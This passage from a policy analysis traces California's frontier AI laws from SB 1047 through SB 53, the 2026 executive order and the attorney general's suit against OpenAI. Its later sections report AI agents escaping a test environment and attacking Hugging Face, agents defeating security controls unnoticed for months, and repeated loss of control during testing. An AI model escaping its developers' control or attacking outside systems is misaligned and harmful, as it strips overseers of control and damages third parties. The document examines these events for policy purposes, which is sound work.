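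Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and follow a safety and security protocol specifying its tests and the conditions that would require a shutdown. It also had to audit its own compliance, using outside auditors "as appropriate", and could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

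The bill would have required all developers of covered models to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers could not have stopped employees from reporting violations to the attorney general, or punished those who did. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the developers' certificates and written safety guidance.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a fine of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have ordered a developer to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fines had no such condition, so the state could have sought one over a poor safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt.

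Wiener began softening the bill well before Anthropic's letter. By March, a developer that misjudged a model in good faith could comply by reporting the error and taking the model out of operation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The 16 April version, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), turned the compulsory safety determination into an optional exemption and no longer required developers to follow practices that only academics or nonprofits recommended. But one later draft tightened the bill by dropping the exemption, so that every covered model fell under the main duties, and by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028.

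### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company opposed the bill as it stood but promised support if the Legislature made all the changes the company had proposed.

Anthropic's main proposal was to punish companies for catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them. Each developer would write its own safety protocol, and the state would check only that the company published it, followed it and told the truth about it. If a disaster occurred, the protocol's quality would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that regulators were likely to get the details wrong because even the companies were still learning. Its own safety policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when staff first applied it to a product.

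The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The table compares it with the main requests.

| Anthropic's request | Result | Effect on the bill's force |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Mostly granted: a board and the Government Operations Agency took over some powers | Weaker: no specialist regulator |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Partly granted: much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek injunctions | Weaker: harder to fine a company for a poor protocol |
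| Make the protocol's quality count in deciding liability | Granted | Stronger after a disaster |
| Remove the threat of perjury | Granted | Weaker: less personal risk for executives |
| Let the agency raise the size threshold | Mostly granted: it could update the definition with the board's approval | Depends on later decisions |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before release | Granted: exception for training and evaluation | Little change: fixed a drafting fault |
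| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | Unchanged |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Refused | Unchanged |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Refused | Unchanged |

Anthropic got most of the changes it wanted on enforcement but few of those it wanted on reporting. The largest loss for the bill's supporters was the power to fine a company before any harm had occurred. The attorney general could still sue at that stage, but mainly to make the company comply.

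On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain of this. This was less than the full support Anthropic had offered if all its changes were made. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

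Wiener acknowledged the influence, saying he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The specific requests, the matching text and this admission from the bill's author are some of the best evidence of company influence on any Californian AI bill.

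The committee also went beyond Anthropic's letter. It moved the start of outside audits from 2028 to 2026, a stricter requirement that Anthropic hadn't proposed. The bill had banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" critical harm. The committee changed this to "will cause or materially enable", which is harder to prove. Anthropic's liability proposal itself built on the first version of the bill, which had required the new division to draft jury instructions that took account of how rigorous a company's protocol was.

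### Supporters and opponents

In April 2024, the official list had 41 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies, and nine opponents, all business associations, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress. The largest AI developers later opposed the bill under their own names. Meta wrote to lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation in California, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

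Opponents of the bill included the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, turned up unannounced to attack the bill at an event where start-up founders were questioning Wiener. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford also opposed it.

Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, urged state legislators to reject it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, came out against it. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the Assembly for the added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

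The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. Supporters included researchers who had pioneered the field, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and film people such as Mark Hamill and J. J. Abrams. Supporters had their own interests, and not all of them were worried about bioweapons. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account from the supporters' side, concedes that the union's first letter seemed to be mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs.

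OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against some opponents' suspicion that the largest AI companies were behind the bill and wanted it to keep out competitors. That would have been a recognised form of regulatory capture, and the three companies would have been among those to benefit. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the biggest developers because it treated models adapted from existing ones more leniently than new ones.

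### Votes and polls

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then accepted the changes by 30 to 9, according to a legal summary by Bustamante. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though the amendments made the bill milder on enforcement. Evidently the amendments didn't win over the opponents, and the campaign against the bill was reaching at least some legislators.

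Newsom ran even less risk of an override than usual when he vetoed SB 1047. Most of the bills he vetoed that year had passed with two-thirds support, but SB 1047 had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the 54 needed for an override. (Astral Codex Ten gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, which would also have fallen short.)

Poll results on the bill depended on who wrote the question. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents published a poll whose wording emphasised new bureaucracy and damage to innovation. Supporters replied with a question that people on both sides had helped to write, and Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports a national YouGov poll that found nearly 80% in favour. Wording can't explain the whole gap between 62% and 80%, because the two polls surveyed different populations.

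The 62% figure deserves the most weight because both sides helped write the question. Even so, most respondents had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to a short description of it. The result suggests that voters liked the idea of safety rules for large AI models, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have punished a governor for vetoing this particular bill.

### Newsom's arguments for the veto

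In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might be warranted. But he objected to how this bill chose which models to regulate, and to the evidence behind it.

Newsom first argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its risk. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right that a cheap model trained on biological data could be riskier than a huge general one. But nobody knows what the largest new models can do until someone has tested them, and their developers can best afford the tests. A bill that missed some dangerous models could still have made others safer. The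 final version also let the Government Operations Agency update the bill's definition of a covered model from 2027, so the state could have changed an outdated threshold.

Wiener's concessions had made this objection stronger. The first version covered any model that performed about as well as a very large one, however little it cost to train. The $100 million minimum reassured small developers but exempted cheaper models of equal ability. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so he can't have thought that a size threshold was enough reason to reject a bill. However, a crude threshold matters less when the duties are lighter, as they are in SB 53.

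Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". This objection would be strong against a bill on discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on the use, but it is weaker against one aimed at bioweapons and cyberattacks. A terrorist who adapts a general model won't obey rules on high-risk uses, so the developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the attack. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help plan an attack, whereas a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from planning one on its machine. The bill's main duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer wouldn't have had to repeat them for every harmless product built on it.

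He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own administration. Anthropic partly agreed with him, because it thought nobody yet knew the best safety practices, but it concluded that companies should be allowed to write their own protocols and revise them as they learned. It also warned that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, so waiting was risky. The bill's safety tests, audits and incident reports would have produced some of the missing evidence.

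The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thought the veto message contradicted itself. He said the bill mainly required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow a safety protocol, which is close to what Newsom said the state must require. That summary is mostly fair, though it plays down the bill's liability provisions, the part much of the industry disliked.

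Newsom put less weight on competitiveness in his veto message than in his public remarks. He noted that California was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he didn't mention tax revenue or companies leaving. Earlier that month he had told Salesforce's Marc Benioff, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." He worried about the effect of signing several wrong bills over a few years, which is more plausible than the claim that SB 1047 alone would drive companies out.

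Supporters could answer that the bill applied to developers wherever they were based, and that many had already promised to do much of what it required. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had committed to publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, called the burden feasible. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also cited the 32 companies in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), arguing that the number made the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

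### Did the industry cause the veto?

*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report written just after the veto, argues in detail that industry pressure contributed to it. Opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought he was unlikely to sign a bill against so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that causes the sharpest swings in income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years.

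These are informed guesses about Newsom's motives. Nobody in the article describes a conversation in which a company or donor changed Newsom's mind. Conway, Tan and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman praised the veto, but that only confirms that they wanted it. Stewart's theory is plausible, but it concerns a fairly distant election. KQED noted that Newsom's presidential hopes were presumably on hold in 2024, though some people still wondered whether he wanted to avoid making enemies in the AI industry. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) goes further, calling the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". The industry did campaign against the bill, but it is much harder to show that Newsom would not have vetoed it without that pressure.

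The text test gives a clear result for the August amendments and almost none for the veto. A veto for any reason would have satisfied the companies that wanted no bill. Newsom's complaint about small models also differed from that of opponents, many of whom feared that the bill would burden small developers. He may have reached his view independently, or wanted a reason that didn't sound like the industry's.

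The lobbying came before the veto, but that is weak evidence that it caused the veto, because Newsom had long warned against over-regulation and had already vetoed a bill on self-driving trucks. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* itself calls the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but the money covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047.

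Some of the rival explanations have little to do with company money. Pelosi is close to Newsom and opposed the bill publicly. Many people saw her opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for her seat in Congress. Lofgren had worked on science policy for years and may simply have thought the bill was bad. But she and her Bay Area colleagues represent districts where AI companies are based, so local economic interests could have influenced them as much as they influenced Newsom.

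Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, had a good reason to object to the early text. It required developers to take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from modifying their model into one that caused critical harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the user. Once it has published the model, it can do neither, and users can train the safeguards away. The shutdown rule was also ambiguous, because it referred to copies controlled by "a person" rather than by the developer. Wiener partly addressed these problems in the final bill, which required companies to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

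An academic who builds on open models can lose out if Meta stops publishing them, even without owning Meta shares. In an August letter to Wiener that supported some of the bill's provisions, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) cited a report that Meta would not release one of its models in the European Union. This kind of opposition was probably sincere, but it wasn't always separate from the companies' interests. Li, for instance, argued that the shutdown rule would harm open-source development. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, had invested in her start-up, though she might well have held the same view without the investment.

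Sincere disagreement and business pressure could both have contributed to the veto, and Newsom's remarks to Benioff suggest that he didn't see them as separate. He believed that California's lead in AI was valuable and that the wrong laws could damage it. Structural power would work this way on a governor who needed no persuading, and this explanation is better supported than the theory that donors dictated the veto.

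Newsom's later actions are evidence against the view that California's economic dependence on technology companies alone explains the veto. He signed SB 53 and revived the idea of a kill switch even though the state was no less dependent on those companies. But SB 53 was a milder law, and the security incidents that preceded the 2026 order gave him some of the evidence he had asked for in 2024.

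## SB 53 and the return of stricter safety rules, 2025 to 2026

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53, his second bill on frontier AI, on 7 January 2025, after Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. By November 2026 he was promoting recommendations that went further than SB 1047 in several respects, including giving the state the power to shut down a dangerous model.

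He therefore changed course twice, for different reasons. In 2025 he did so mostly because the bill had changed. In 2026 he asked for stricter rules after AI agents had attacked outside organisations.

### The expert group

The experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The executive summary of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls California "the epicenter of global AI innovation" and aims to support the industry while addressing substantial risks. The report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", as quoted in *California takes another crack at regulating AI*. The experts recommended independent scrutiny of AI models and wrote that evidence of the models' potential to help with weapons of mass destruction had grown since March.

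The approach they outlined became known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A transparency law is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use later. The approach also answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

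Until July 2025, SB 53 was mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main duties on developers after the experts published their report, and the law's opening findings credit their principles. This is good evidence that the report shaped the law. Newsom had chosen the experts, so the report also gave him a way to influence the bill long before he had to sign or veto it.

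Some of the people who worked on the policy have since moved to the companies or the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the expert group with Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, is now at Anthropic. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Dean Ball is now at OpenAI and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. Few people understand both frontier models and the law, so some movement is hard to avoid. Because the moves came after the work, they are weak evidence that companies influenced it, but Anthropic and OpenAI now have staff who know the state's thinking well.

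### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training a model in stages. Large frontier developers, defined by a $500 million revenue test that counts their affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties.

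SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
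- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company may weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

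Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, and large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose.

Developers have 15 days to tell the office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If an employee who works on these risks reports a serious danger or a violation, the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and must give anyone who uses it monthly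 updates on what they have done about the report.

Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, and the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but face no fine under this law if they don't.

The table compares SB 53 with the final version of SB 1047.

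| Provision | SB 1047 (2024, veto) | SB 53 (2025, law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in cost | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties depend on the company's revenue |
| Updating the definition | State agency, with a board's approval | State department recommends; Legislature decides |
| Property damage that counts | $500 million | Over $1 billion |
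| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one; redactions allowed | Write, publish and follow one; redactions allowed |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn off models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None; company describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
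| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle critical safety risks |
| Large cloud customers | Identity checks | No requirement |
| Penalties | Tied to the model's cost, mostly after harm | Up to $1 million, with no need to show harm |
| Liability for a disaster | Quality of the safety plan counts | No provision |

SB 53 is milder in almost every respect, but it adds a requirement that companies publish a report with each new model. Its enforcement is also stricter in one way, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own promises before anyone is hurt.

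### What legislators removed, and who wanted it gone

An earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent third-party audits, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. The Assembly removed this requirement in amendments dated 5 September 2025, eight days before the final vote, partly to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. Lobbying is a plausible reason for the removal of the audits, since companies would have had to pay for them and open themselves to criticism. But the article doesn't identify which company or association asked for the deletion, and the companies and associations didn't all want the same thing.

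Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was proud to have worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table", as quoted in *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor campaigned against it as it had against SB 1047. It asked Newsom in a public letter in August 2025 to have California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill.

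OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then meet the state's reporting requirements by following those rules. The provision applies only to incident reporting, and following the European code doesn't satisfy it.

Anthropic did much better. SB 53 gave it three things that the Legislature had refused it in August 2024. The law does not require identity checks on cloud customers, its whistleblower protection is narrower, and companies have 15 days to report incidents. SB 53 also adopts half of the bargain Anthropic proposed in 2024, in that the state checks only whether a company publishes its safety plan, follows it and tells the truth about it. The law omits the other half, which would have made the plan's quality a factor in deciding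 liability.

Even so, this is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than the 2024 amendments were. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and after the veto he had good reason to drop most of what the industry disliked, regardless of who had asked. The experts had also recommended transparency. Anthropic's support probably mattered in another way, by letting Newsom sign a safety law that a leading developer had said it could accept.

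SB 53's milder text won over few opponents in the Senate. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The main change was that the governor signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its most visible requirement, that large developers publish a safety policy, changed little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published such policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The law's findings acknowledge that the major developers did this voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most ambitious ones failed.

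This supports the view that companies strongly influence what a safety law contains, even when they can't prevent one. However, a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires large developers to have a policy, and they can be fined for ignoring it or lying about it. The law has also inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

It is hard to judge what else the law has achieved, because the incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks produced under it are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of the incidents each year from January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that companies report enough about serious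 incidents.

A gap in those reporting requirements became clear in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under SB 53, a developer must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Other harm must be reported only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which is a very high bar. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have reasonably argued that the law didn't require it to report the attack.

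### The laws and the executive order of September 2026

In early September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. SB 813's reviewers look for safety risks, while the auditors registered under AB 1405 check whether systems comply with state law, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The two laws create a profession and set standards for it, but they don't yet require frontier developers to give the reviewers access.

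Newsom took up that question on 18 September in Executive Order N-9-26, which sets deadlines for one state agency and imposes no duty on any company. These terms are more modest than the promise in the press release to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", or Kuang's report that the order revived parts of SB 1047, would suggest.

By 1 May 2027, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and application procedure for verification organisations. By 1 December 2027 it must complete a further set of statutory tasks, which are evidently those for the auditors' registry. The agency also had until 16 November 2026 to send Newsom recommendations on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to state law:

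- placing verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories
- having the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the recent incidents

The last item suggests that Newsom's administration also doubted whether SB 53 covered what had happened in July.

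### The November recommendations

The agency's recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than the order asked, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each to write its own. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also need a verified plan for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

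SB 1047 did not limit recursive self-improvement and left developers to write their own safety plans. Its original version let a court order a model's deletion after harm or an imminent threat, but the new proposal would let the state order a shutdown directly.

The agency consulted four outside experts. Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich are professors. Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later worked in the White House.

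The governor's announcement labels "emergency shutdown authority" and the other powers "NEW", but California doesn't have them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Binding on developers since January 2026 |
| Certification of verification organisations | Law; agency must publish criteria by May 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors | Law; agency has until December 2027 |
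| Independent testing of every developer | Recommendation |
| State safety standards | Recommendation |
| Shutdown plans and emergency shutdown orders | Recommendation |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Recommendation |

Only the Legislature can turn the recommendations into duties for companies, and Newsom's successor will sign or veto the bills. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Companies would have a full session to seek changes, and earlier bills suggest that many of these provisions would change.

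California also lacks some of the means to enforce such rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposed federal regulation that included severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that the proposal's main requirements relied on evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors "that do not yet exist", and that building them would take years. California's plan has the same weakness. SB 813 is therefore a sensible place to start, but if the state makes verification compulsory before there are enough competent assessors, it may get reports of little value.

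A kill switch also would not have helped much in July until somebody noticed the problem. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told the company, days after the attack. Better monitoring and prompt reporting might have helped more.

### Why Newsom changed course

The July incidents are the most direct explanation for the new demands of 2026. The executive order cites AI agents that defeated security controls and hacked other companies, some of them undetected for months, and apparent attempts by people to use AI products to make bioweapons. These cases provided some of the evidence that Newsom had asked for in 2024 as a basis for regulation.

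The Governor of California (2026) first responded on 10 August by announcing a programme to protect state systems and critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. The order aimed at AI companies came five weeks later, after further incidents had come to light. This sequence is consistent with a governor reacting to events, and perhaps also to press coverage.

The incidents do less to explain the two September laws, because legislators had introduced both bills in 2025 and OpenAI supported them. Newsom might well have signed them even without the incidents.

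The public was already uneasy about AI before July. By January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) had reviewed a proposed ballot measure on the oversight of frontier AI companies. The Miami Herald reported that Newsom spoke at a conference in Washington about the need to "democratize the economy" and pointed to the concentration of wealth among AI billionaires. The newspaper linked that concentration to protests against data centres. Culpepper would expect the companies to lose influence as the dispute drew more public attention. SB 1047 had drawn attention mostly from politicians and people in technology, but by late 2026 AI had become an issue for ordinary voters.

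AI company leaders were also asking for regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios. Newsom's order cites company leaders who wanted the industry to slow down and invited stricter rules, and his press release said that AI chief executives were "begging for regulation". Their public support made acting less politically risky for Newsom, because he had less reason to fear that stricter rules would drive companies out of California.

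2026 is also a poor test of whether Newsom would defy the industry, because the laws he signed had the support of a leading developer, and the proposals that developers might fight, such as a state shutdown order, are still only recommendations. Companies that support regulation in principle may also object to specific powers. OpenAI wanted federal rules on testing and audits, but it might still oppose letting a Californian official turn off its models.

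Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so bold proposals are also politically easier for him. He can take credit for the recommendations, while the next governor will have to negotiate the bills, deal with the companies' objections and manage the budget if AI shares fall. Publishing recommendations seven weeks before he leaves office is a less risky commitment than signing SB 1047 would have been, though this doesn't mean he is insincere.

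Newsom's national ambitions probably influenced how he presented the policy. His signing statement for SB 53 described the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A year later he was attacking President Trump by name and urging Congress to adopt California's rules as a national minimum, as one would expect from someone preparing to run for president. But in 2024 people had suggested that the same ambition led him to veto SB 1047, to avoid angering technology donors. Ambition can explain both decisions only if something else changed the politics of AI in the meantime, most likely public opinion.

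California's budget depended more on technology companies' stock pay in 2026 than in 2024. If dependence alone determined policy, Newsom should have become more cautious. It may still have affected the kinds of measures he chose. He preferred transparency in 2025, and certification and further study in 2026, all of which cost companies little in the short term.

### California's suit against OpenAI

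On 16 November 2026, two days before the recommendations appeared, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, naming the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company it controls as defendants. His office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

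California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

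OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case has just begun, and no court has tested the allegations.

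Bonta relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and governments have used it against makers of lead paint and opioids. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, argued that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Applying nuisance law to the risk that AI agents pose to anyone with a computer is fairly novel, so the nuisance claim may be harder to win.

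The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, although some of the allegations resemble conduct that law prohibits, such as making misleading statements about risk. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta would have to connect the company's conduct to SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which the older laws don't require.

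The older laws allow only small fines. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if a court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one, as a separate violation. The other remedies are probably a greater risk to OpenAI. Bonta wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a judge to order changes in how it develops and tests models. Such an order could impose duties on OpenAI that the Legislature has never imposed on the industry.

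OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. The same month, four advocacy groups separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites incidents involving Anthropic's models. Still, the Hugging Face attack was unusually serious, and a prosecutor can reasonably start with the strongest case.

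Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta can sue a company without Newsom's permission, even if it has the governor's support. He also doesn't have to balance the state budget or answer for a fall in tax revenue. His complaint calls California "a global hub in the technology industry" and praises AI's potential for economic growth, but concludes that AI can achieve that potential only if companies develop it safely.

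Bonta's lawsuit was part of a wider reaction to the July incident. Attorneys general elsewhere also pressed OpenAI, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that Pennsylvania's joined a coalition doing so. By November Bonta and Newsom both wanted stricter oversight, so the suit doesn't show what Bonta would have done against the governor's wishes. His independence allowed him to sue in 2026, but it had also allowed him to settle in 2025, when he let OpenAI's restructuring proceed in exchange for safety commitments and regular meetings with his office.

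## Chatbots and children: a stricter and a milder bill

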